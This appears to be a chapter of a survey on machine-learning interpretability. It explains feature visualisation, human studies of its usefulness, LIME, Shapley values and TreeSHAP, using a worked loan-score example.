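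Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network that sorted full-sized photographs into 1,000 classes. They maximised the score for one class, with the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty. An advantage of using a class score is that we know from the class label what the image should show. The images were recognisable, though one image often combined several views of the same object.

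They used the class's raw score rather than its probability. A network calculates the probabilities by comparing the scores of all the classes, so an image can make "dog" more probable just by lowering the score for "cat". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from raw scores, but suggest that the reason may simply be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

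### Why unrestricted images look like noise

Without a penalty, gradient ascent usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activates the unit strongly. For example, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a colour image, each between 0 and 1, and half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. In an ordinary photograph, the positive and negative contributions largely cancel out. But a viewer would hardly notice if every number changed by 0.01, and if each change matches the sign of its weight, the activation rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.

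Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. They do not fully understand what causes the patterns, but think part of the cause is layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

They describe three kinds of remedy:

- The analyst can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. This removes noise but also discourages real edges.
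- Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes.
- A second model, trained on real images, can keep the result close to what a photograph might show.

According to *DORA* (2022), the method of Olah and colleagues also reduces noise by adjusting an image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels. Olah and colleagues explain that this changes which peaks of the objective the search is likely to reach, but not where those peaks are.

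Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 method is an example of the third remedy. They took a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image, and searched for the code y that maximised

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the generated image and ‖y‖ is the size of the code. The search could then reach only images that the generator was able to produce, and many of the results looked almost like photographs.

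A realistic picture may still misrepresent what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. The images also tended to get worse the more the design of the network under study differed from that of the network used to train the generator. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, a powerful restriction of this kind makes it unclear whether a pattern comes from the network, the restriction or both. Olah and colleagues see a general trade-off in which weak restrictions produce strange images, while strong ones bring back the misleading combinations, such as lawn mowers with grass, that generated images were supposed to avoid.

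### Several pictures for one unit

A single picture can suggest too narrow a description of a unit. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that the 2009 method gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the unit's activation the same. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addressed this by starting the search from averages of different groups of real images.

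Olah and colleagues found a simpler solution, which was to generate several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, they calculate a table of numbers G, in which the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (response of channel i × response of channel j)

The table records which patterns tend to occur together in the image. The diversity term is

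− sum over all pairs of images of the cosine similarity of their tables

where cosine similarity is 1 for tables with the same proportions and lower for tables that differ more. Maximising this term along with the activation pushes the images apart.

In one case, an ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images had fur but no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, because the diversity term forces the images to differ, it can add details unrelated to the unit.

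Some units have no single description. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more learned features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. These combinations overlap, so a single neuron would help represent several unrelated features.

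Single neurons may often be the wrong thing to study. Gradient ascent can maximise a weighted sum of activations as easily as one activation, but researchers have to choose the weights. In 2017, Olah and colleagues reported that random combinations often seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons, and said they had almost no idea how to find the best combinations. Researchers later developed sparse autoencoders for this purpose, especially for language models.

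### The hidden unit in the loan-score model

The two approved applicants activate the loan-score model's hidden unit, h = max(0, S + P − 1), most strongly. Both have savings and a clean payment record, but only one has a job. An analyst who looked at all eight activations could correctly conclude that the unit activates only when an applicant has both savings and a clean record, whether or not they have a job.

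This is the interaction that partial dependence and the first regression hid. But the analysis does not show that the unit has a weight of 4 in the score. The same two applicants would activate the unit most if the weight were 1 or −4, although with −4 the combination would lower their scores. The analyst would have to read the weight separately or measure how the score changes.

To generate an input instead, we have to let S, P and J take any value. A search that starts from S = 0.2 and P = 0.3 makes no progress, because h is 0 there and stays 0 after any small change. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the sum that a unit receives before it applies its non-linear function. Here the sum is S + P − 1, which rises without limit as S and P increase, so the search produces meaningless values. Goode (2020), in *Looking into NN "Interpretation" Methods*, had the same difficulty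 with a small network that identified irises by petal length and width. The unrestricted search returned negative petal sizes.

A penalty keeps the values within bounds but also influences the answer. If we maximise

S + P − 1 − λ(J² + S² + P²)

the result is S = P = 1/(2λ) and J = 0. With λ = ½, this gives an applicant with savings and a clean record, as it should. With λ = 1, both values are only ½, and the unit's real activation is 0. In either case the generated applicant has no job, which might suggest that the unit responds to unemployment. The unit ignores J, and the zero comes entirely from the penalty.

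Generated inputs still have the advantage that they can distinguish units with the same top examples. At the bank where past applicants had savings if and only if they had a clean record, a unit that responded only to savings would have the same top examples as h. Gradient ascent on each unit's sum would raise only S for the savings unit, but both S and P for h.

### Low error in place of high activation

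O'Reilly's article on interpreting machine learning describes a variant of maximum activation analysis for random forests and other tree ensembles, which have no neurons. It treats a tree's low error on a case as the equivalent of high activation. The analyst records each tree's error on each case and checks whether similar cases consistently have their lowest errors on the same trees. The article also gives an idealised neural network example, in which a good customer and a fraudulent one activate different groups of neurons.

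Suppose two trees predict the loan scores and the ensemble averages their predictions. One tree splits only on whether the applicant has a job. It predicts the average score of each group, which is 3 points for applicants with a job and 1 point for the rest. The other tree splits on savings and then on the payment record, and it predicts 5 points for applicants with both and 1 point for everybody else.

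| Applicants | Error of the job tree | Error of the savings-and-record tree |
|---|---|---|
| The six refused | 1 point | 1 point |
| The two approved | 3 points | 1 point |

The second tree fits both approved applicants much better, which suggests an interaction between savings and payment record, since that tree uses both. The comparison with activation is loose because measuring an error requires the correct answer, while an activation depends only on the input. A tree can also come close to the correct answer by luck.

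### Experiments with people

Researchers had used generated images for about a decade before anybody measured whether they help people predict what a unit does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the method of Olah and colleagues on GoogLeNet, a widely studied image network. Participants looked at images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. The example images were synthetic for some participants or trials and photographs for others. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

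In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave a harder task to 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Synthetic images should be especially useful for this task if, as supporters of the method say, they isolate what causes the activation.

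Guessing would give 50 per cent in both tasks:

| Experiment | Synthetic examples | Natural examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Second experiment, nine images from each extreme | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Second experiment, one strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Covered photographs (2021) | about 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

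In the first task, synthetic images helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. Participants who answered correctly were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Using units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret made no significant difference either, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the weak results.

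Photographs may have had an advantage partly because the test images were photographs too. A participant could match a bird with other birds without knowing whether the unit responded to feathers or beaks. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how networks handle natural images. The second task is a better test of whether people know which part of an image matters, and in that task the two kinds of example helped equally, but not much. A participant who ignored the examples and always chose the copy that left the main object more visible would have been right about 63 per cent of the time.

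Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of task with nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. They had expected that units in larger networks might be easier to interpret, because these networks have more neurons to share out among their learned features. They found no such improvement, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants answered about 80 per cent of the tasks correctly with photographs, which were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both. Synthetic images were much more helpful for one network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, but still less helpful than photographs.

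### Moderate activations

All these results come from test images at the extremes of a unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment on two of the networks with slightly less extreme test images, from around the 99th percentile of activations, but kept the examples shown to participants as extreme as before. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, so the researchers saw no reason to think that the less extreme images activated the units differently.

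This is a serious limitation, because most images activate a unit only moderately or not at all. For example, h and a unit that computes S + P are both highest for the two applicants with savings and a clean record, so their top examples are identical. But for our refused applicant, who has savings but no clean record, h is 0 and the other unit is at half its maximum. Similarly, if cats activate a polysemantic unit at full strength and cars activate it at 70 per cent, the top examples may all be cats. Looking at photographs from the whole range of activations avoids this problem, which is easy to do with a dataset.

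### Whether the images reflect normal processing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether GoogLeNet processes generated images as it processes photographs. They generated an image for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

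Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also lacks a photograph's texture. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to features such as object parts, and a good generated image of a cat should activate the same units there as a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the generated images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They tested only one generation method in detail, on the final layer of one network, so the result may not hold for every method. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the generated images become misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

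Their mathematical argument applies to any method based on maximum activation. They asked what a person could predict about a function from its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. In general, no prediction is guaranteed to be correct, not even one about whether a new input's value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true even if the person knows that the function is a neural network, or that it never falls when an input rises.

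For example, someone who knew only the highest and lowest possible loan scores could not tell whether the real model, 2J + 4h, or the simple formula, 2J + 2S + 2P, was right. Both give a maximum of 6 points, to an applicant with all three advantages, and a minimum of 0, to an applicant with none. But the real model gives the refused applicant 2 points, which is closer to the minimum, while the simple formula gives 4, which is closer to the maximum and enough for approval.

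The proof rules out a guarantee, but generated images may still lead to useful guesses about the networks that people actually train. Participants who saw them did better than chance in the easier experiments. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other methods, such as examples from a dataset. Olah and colleagues worked this way with the supposed dog's head unit. Generated images suggested that it responded to fur, and they used photographs to check.

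## Local surrogate models and Shapley values, from 2016

Maximum activation analysis requires access to a network's neurons. In the same years, other researchers developed methods that explain individual predictions without access to the model's internals. The best known are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017.

### The 2016 argument

Ribeiro and colleagues argued for model-agnostic methods because they let developers choose any model, and used text, images and sound as examples. A language has so many words that no short set of rules could judge the tone of a sentence accurately, so a developer who insisted on a readable model would have to accept an inaccurate one.

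If explanations can take any form, different people can get different accounts of the same model. One person may want only the evidence for a prediction, while another wants to know what would have changed it. People also differ in how much they will read. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050.

To illustrate the choice of units, they explained how two models classified the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on individual words, and the other was a neural network that first turned the sentence into a list of numbers. Both explanations were bar charts of words. For the network, "not" and "bad" both got positive weights because together they made the sentence positive. The chart could not show that neither word would have had that effect alone. Savings and payment record cause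 the same difficulty in the loan-score model.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a black box is harder to correct. A developer can build a user's feedback directly into some readable models, but may have to remove an input from a black box and retrain it. They also accepted that a readable model may be the better choice when a few carefully chosen inputs make it as accurate as a black box. Rudin later argued that this is often the case.

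### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a surrogate that has to match the model only near one case:

1. Describe the case by yes/no components that a person can recognise. For a text, these can be the words it contains. For an image, they can be patches of similar pixels.
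2. Make many altered copies by removing components at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted results. The lasso selects a fixed number of components, and least squares then sets their coefficients.

In mathematical terms, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

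L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as its number of non-zero coefficients. L is the weighted mismatch between the two models:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, D(x, z) is the distance between the original case x and a copy z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

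Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. The choice of components also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole picture.

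### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people who know nothing about machine learning to choose between two classifiers. Both sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The first scored 94.0 per cent on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The researchers trained the second classifier after removing many such words. It scored lower than the first on the held-back messages, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0 per cent compared with 57.3 per cent.

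Anybody who compared the original test scores would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers showed online workers explanations of up to six words for each of six messages, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They tested each combination of explanation method and message selection method with 100 people. The workers were good at picking the better classifier in every version. They did best with LIME and a procedure that selects messages whose explanations cover many important words without repeating each other.

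In a second experiment, online workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time and removed about 200 words. The retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

The third experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Its 20 training photographs showed every wolf, and no husky, in snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, first without explanations and then with them:

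| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The shortcut was also easy to show, because highlighting the snow reveals it. The newsgroup experiments are better evidence, because the researchers measured the classifiers' accuracy on new data.

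### The refused applicant and the size of the neighbourhood

Our refused applicant scores 2, and the three applicants who differ from them in only one answer score 0, 2 and 6. If we fit a linear formula to just these four, we get 2J + 0S + 4P, which matches all four scores exactly. If we fit it to all eight applicants, weighted equally, we get the global surrogate −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P again.

LIME's weights usually produce something in between. If every differing answer divides an applicant's weight by k, the coefficient for savings is 4/(k + 1) and the coefficient for payment record is 4k/(k + 1):

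| Applicants used | J | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant and the three who differ in one answer | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| All eight, with a third of the weight for each differing answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All eight, equally weighted | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every row is the best linear fit to its own neighbourhood, yet the importance of savings ranges from none to as much as that of the payment record. The first row matches the applicant's individual curves, including their misleading zero for savings. The last row errs the other way, giving weight to savings that add nothing to this applicant's score. No width solves the problem, because a formula without the product S × P cannot express the interaction. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a tree-like network, since a tree can express the interaction.

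Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, soon proposed rules as an alternative. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes "anchors", if-then rules that fix a prediction almost regardless of the other inputs. For our applicant, the rule would be "if there is no clean payment record, refuse". It holds for all four applicants without a clean record and does not cover the rest, so the reader knows where it applies. Like the narrow linear fit, however, it leaves out the savings.

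### What LIME's coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, published the first mathematical analysis of LIME. They studied a simplified version applied to linear models, where the right answer is known. The results were partly reassuring because, with enough perturbed copies of the input, the coefficients settle at fixed values proportional to the model's derivatives, and inputs that the model ignores get coefficients near zero.

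However, the constant of proportionality differs between inputs. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both inputs matter equally, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When the researchers reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second input disappeared from the explanation. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the case being explained generally differs from the model's. The formula in the middle row of our table has this fault too, giving the refused applicant 2.25 points instead of 2.

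In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default software for tables of numbers. This software sorts each input's values into bins, normally four with equal numbers of training cases, and reports the effect of being in a particular bin. Two cases in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. For a linear model that gives an input the weight w, LIME's coefficient approaches

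w × (average value in the case's bin − average value in the other bins)

Suppose the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and our case has the value 1. With four bins, its bin runs from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5. The other three bins together average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33w. With five bins, the case falls in the middle one, from −2 to 2. That bin averages 0, and so do the other four together, so the coefficient is 0 however large w is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten inputs, where changing from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

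A reader who takes a coefficient of zero as a slope will wrongly conclude that the model ignores the input. The zero would be defensible if it meant that the value is about average and so hardly moves the prediction, but the number of bins should not decide which inputs seem to matter.

For non-linear models, changing the width can even reverse a coefficient's sign, as happened in their test on wine data. They recommend large widths to avoid this, and consider the software's default satisfactory. But the default is so wide that it weights all the copies nearly equally, so the steadier explanation is hardly local. With three yes/no inputs, the default they describe would give our applicant coefficients of about 2, 1.8 and 2.2, close to those of the global surrogate.

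Later papers extended the theory to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME's explanations make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, the coefficient LIME gives a patch of an image is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients average the model's gradient along a path from a reference image to the image being explained.

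Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how well local surrogates fit a small neural network at different distances from the case being explained, using 50 cases near the network's decision boundary. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.109 close to the case and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3 per cent of the test points were in the closest region, so the overall figure mostly reflects points further away. Cases near a boundary are probably among the hardest to fit, but they are also the cases applicants are most likely to want explained.

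### Shapley values

Shapley values average over many comparisons, which avoids choosing one neighbourhood. They come from a method the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. In machine learning, the members are the input variables, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

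To calculate the values, imagine that we start with no information about the applicant and expect the average score of 2. We then learn the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change in the expected score. Because the changes depend on the order, we average over all orders. For the refused applicant there are six:

| Order | J | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, S, P | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| J, P, S | +1 | 0 | −1 |
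| S, J, P | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| S, P, J | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| P, J, S | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| P, S, J | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Average** | **+1** | **+0.5** | **−1.5** |

The Shapley values add up to 0, which is the applicant's score of 2 minus the average of 2. The general formula for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M!] × [v(A with j) − v(A)]

where M is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set A of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(A) is the model's average output when the inputs in A have the case's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in A come before j.

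Savings get a Shapley value of +0.5, although removing them would not change this applicant's score. If we learn about the savings before the payment record, the record still has an even chance of being clean, so the savings raise the expected score by 1. If we already know that the record is not clean, the savings add nothing. Each case occurs in half the orders, and the Shapley value is the average of the two. It measures how much learning about the savings changes the expected score on average, not how much the savings add to the final score.

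The applicant therefore can't use the values to decide what to do. A different model, −1 + 2J + S + 3P, has the same average score and gives this applicant the same score and the same Shapley values. In that model, losing the savings would lower the score by 1 point and a clean record would raise it by 3. In the real model, losing the savings would leave the score unchanged and a clean record would raise it by 4.

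For a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Suppose the model is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Before we know xⱼ, its expected contribution is wⱼ times its mean, and afterwards it is wⱼxⱼ. Whatever else we know, the change is

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

A lender produces reason codes this way when it compares an applicant's points with the average for all applicants. With the scorecard −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P, the refused applicant's values are +1, +1 and −1.

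### From LIME to SHAP

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had applied Shapley values to machine learning by 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected them with LIME and introduced the name SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction by a formula of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

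where each z is 1 if we know the input and 0 if we don't. They then listed three properties that such a formula should have:

- **Local accuracy:** the terms add up to the model's output for the case.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall.

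Shapley values are the only ones with all three. LIME can have them too, but only if each set of known inputs gets a particular weight:

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of known inputs and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so the formula must match both the average output and the output for the case exactly. With three inputs, the other six sets all get a weight of ⅓. Lundberg and Lee called this version Kernel SHAP. It is model-agnostic and reaches a given accuracy with fewer model runs than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values.

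They also asked online workers to divide credit in two simple situations. In one, three men won $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and $0. In both situations, the workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. This supports Shapley values as a way to share credit fairly, but the workers did not have to predict what a model would do.

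The proof of uniqueness assumes that we have already decided how to average over unknown inputs. One option, which Kernel SHAP uses by default according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is to let them vary independently of the known ones. This can create unrealistic cases when inputs are correlated. The other option is to average only over cases that fit what we know. For example, suppose 2J + 4S is the formula at the bank whose past applicants had savings if and only if they had a clean payment record. For an applicant with both, the first option gives savings +2 and payment record 0, while the second gives each +1 because learning about either reveals the other. An auditor who wants to know which data the formula uses should choose the first, because the second credits the payment record, which the formula doesn't use.

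### TreeSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's average output for every set of known inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each extra input. TreeSHAP avoids listing the sets by using the structure of decision trees, so it is model-specific. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced the algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

We can write the loan-score model as the sum of two trees. The first gives 2 points for a job. The second splits on the payment record and then, if the record is clean, on savings. It gives 4 points only if the record is clean and the applicant has savings. A feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the two trees, so we can compute the values for each tree separately.

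At each question, a case follows its own branch if the input is known. If the input is unknown, the case is split between both branches in proportion to the training cases that went each way. For the refused applicant, the share that reaches the 4-point leaf is ¼ when neither input is known, ½ when only savings are known, and 0 once the payment record is known. The expected outputs are therefore 1, 2 and 0. The Shapley values are ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × 0 = +0.5 for savings and ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 2) = −1.5 for payment record. The tree doesn't use the job, so the calculation can ignore it.

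TreeSHAP does this for all sets at once. As it moves down a tree, it records what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch. For M inputs and T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, the running time grows in proportion to T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^M. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 inputs, in 0.08 seconds.

An earlier method for trees considered features only in the order the tree tests them. For our applicant, it would assign 0 to savings and −1 to payment record, but if the tree tested savings first, the values would be +1 and −2. Both trees compute the same function, so the explanation would depend on an arbitrary detail of how the tree was built. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence.

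The 2018 paper also separates interactions from the effects of single inputs. For the refused applicant, savings alone get +1, the payment record alone gets −1, and the combination gets another −1. With +1 for the job, the total is still 0. Unlike the three ordinary Shapley values, this version shows that the missing clean record cancels the benefit of the savings.

TreeSHAP is fast enough to explain every case in a large dataset. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that model-agnostic methods would need more than three years of processor time to compute reliable interaction values for 10,745 visits by kidney patients. They use collections of local explanations to study the whole model. A common summary is the average size of each input's Shapley values, but in the loan-score model this is 1 for all three inputs, so the interaction is again hidden.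 A plot of the individual values would show it, because the Shapley value for savings is +1.5 for applicants with a clean record and +0.5 for those without.

Newer algorithms are faster still. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that, in tests on five text datasets with trees up to 100 levels deep, TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, while a successor, Linear TreeSHAP, took 7 to 87. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other kinds of model, including some graph neural networks. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that people also train trees to imitate another model and then apply TreeSHAP to the trees. The resulting values are exact for the trees, but their reliability for the original model depends on how closely the trees imitate it.

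### When repeated runs disagree

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, so running either one twice can produce different explanations of the same prediction. In an experiment explaining predictions for 250 people in census data, Burger drew two samples for each person from the same pool of similar real people. The surrogate's most important input changed between the two samples for 8 per cent of the 250. When LIME generated artificial cases instead, the top input differed from the original one for 90 per cent. Someone can also deliberately build a model that makes these explanations misleading.

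LIME is steadier with more copies, but it needs more of them when the neighbourhood is narrow or there are many components. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper limit on the number needed. This limit grows at least sixteenfold with each extra component, but LIME may need far fewer copies in practice. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that a suitable neighbourhood width is hard to find when there are many inputs.

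SHAP has the same problem when it relies on sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan refusal that one run attributed mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and applicant attributed it mainly to savings, checking account status and credit history. Each run filled in the unknown inputs from a different background sample of 100 past cases.

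How often this happens depends on the data. On a set of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on a neural network disagreed about the most important input in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top input kept its place in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The total distance between two sets of values was usually small even when the ranking changed, because inputs with similar values can swap places. If a lender reports only the top few reasons, those reasons can therefore change between runs even when the distance is small. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

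Many programs reduce estimation error with paired sampling, which matches each random set of known inputs with the set of all the other inputs. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between such pairs, so pairing removes irrelevant variation. *PolySHAP* (2026) gets more accurate estimates by adding products of inputs to Kernel SHAP's regression. These methods reduce the error for a given background sample, but a new sample changes the Shapley values themselves.

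Hwang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the background more carefully. Selecting a representative sample reduced disagreement about the top input from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent. Replacing the sample with a few typical cases made repeated runs much more consistent, but in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons on the borrower data, the top three inputs differed substantially from those obtained with the full background.

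TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, but retraining the model can still change the explanation. For models that aren't tree-based, Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating it for a whole dataset is slow. A lender could easily repeat it for one refused applicant, but would then have to decide what to write in the refusal letter if the reasons differed between runs.

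## Classification schemes since 2017 and the case against them

In March 2017, Patrick Hall was seeing around two new libraries, algorithms or papers on interpretation a day. He, SriSatish Ambati and Wen Phan tried to classify the methods in an O'Reilly article that month. Many other writers have tried since. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field. Such surveys mostly agree on the main distinctions but often disagree about where a particular method belongs.

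### Four criteria from 2017

Hall and colleagues sorted interpretation methods by four criteria:

1. Scope is whether a method describes the whole model or a small region of it, such as a cluster of similar customers.
2. Complexity is the kind of function the method can explain. The simplest functions are linear and monotonic. Others, like the loan-score model, are monotonic but not linear, and most machine-learning algorithms produce functions that are neither.
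3. Applicability is whether the method works on many kinds of model or only one.
4. Understanding and trust are the method's benefits to people. It adds to understanding if it reveals how the model works or gives details about its outputs, and to trust if it lets people check that the model is stable and dependable.

Hall and colleagues describe max-points-lost, a method of generating reason codes for monotonic models. It compares an applicant with the ideal customer and gives the input with the largest gap as the main reason for refusal. Our refused applicant has a job and savings, so the method correctly gives the payment record, the only gap, as the reason. An applicant with savings but neither a job nor a clean record has two equal gaps, although only a clean record would get the loan approved. The lender can infer from monotonicity which direction of change in an input helps, but not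 how much it helps.

Hall and colleagues classify regression coefficients as global, because one coefficient applies to every case, and as typically model-specific. Surrogate models are generally global too, although an analyst can fit one to a small region, as LIME does. They can help explain functions of any complexity, but there are few, if any, theoretical guarantees that a surrogate represents the original model well.

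Maximum activation analysis is local in this scheme, because it shows how a model's internal parts handle particular cases or groups of cases. Hall and colleagues call it a general idea that is probably model-specific in practice. They define sensitivity analysis as checking whether a model's results stay stable when someone alters the data. Its scope depends on the technique, so it is global with a global surrogate and local with LIME.

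The fourth criterion does little to separate the methods. Hall and colleagues say roughly the same of nearly every technique, that it increases trust if its results are stable and agree with expert knowledge. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. A lender might find the formula −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P sensible, even though it gets the effect of savings wrong for every applicant. *Transparent AI* cites a 2023 study in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew.

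### Molnar's schemes

Christoph Molnar's textbook has contained two classification schemes. In the earlier text, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, he applies several separate criteria to each method. He writes that reading the weights of a linear model is model-specific because interpreting a model that is readable by design is always model-specific by definition. This definition is too broad. Molnar also points out that an analyst can compute permutation importance for a decision tree, and this involves shuffling the tree's inputs without reading the tree.

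The earlier text also sorts methods by what they produce, which can be a number for each input feature, a plot, the model's internal parts, a data point or a readable model. Molnar concedes that these categories overlap, because a weight in a linear model is both an internal part and a number for one input feature.

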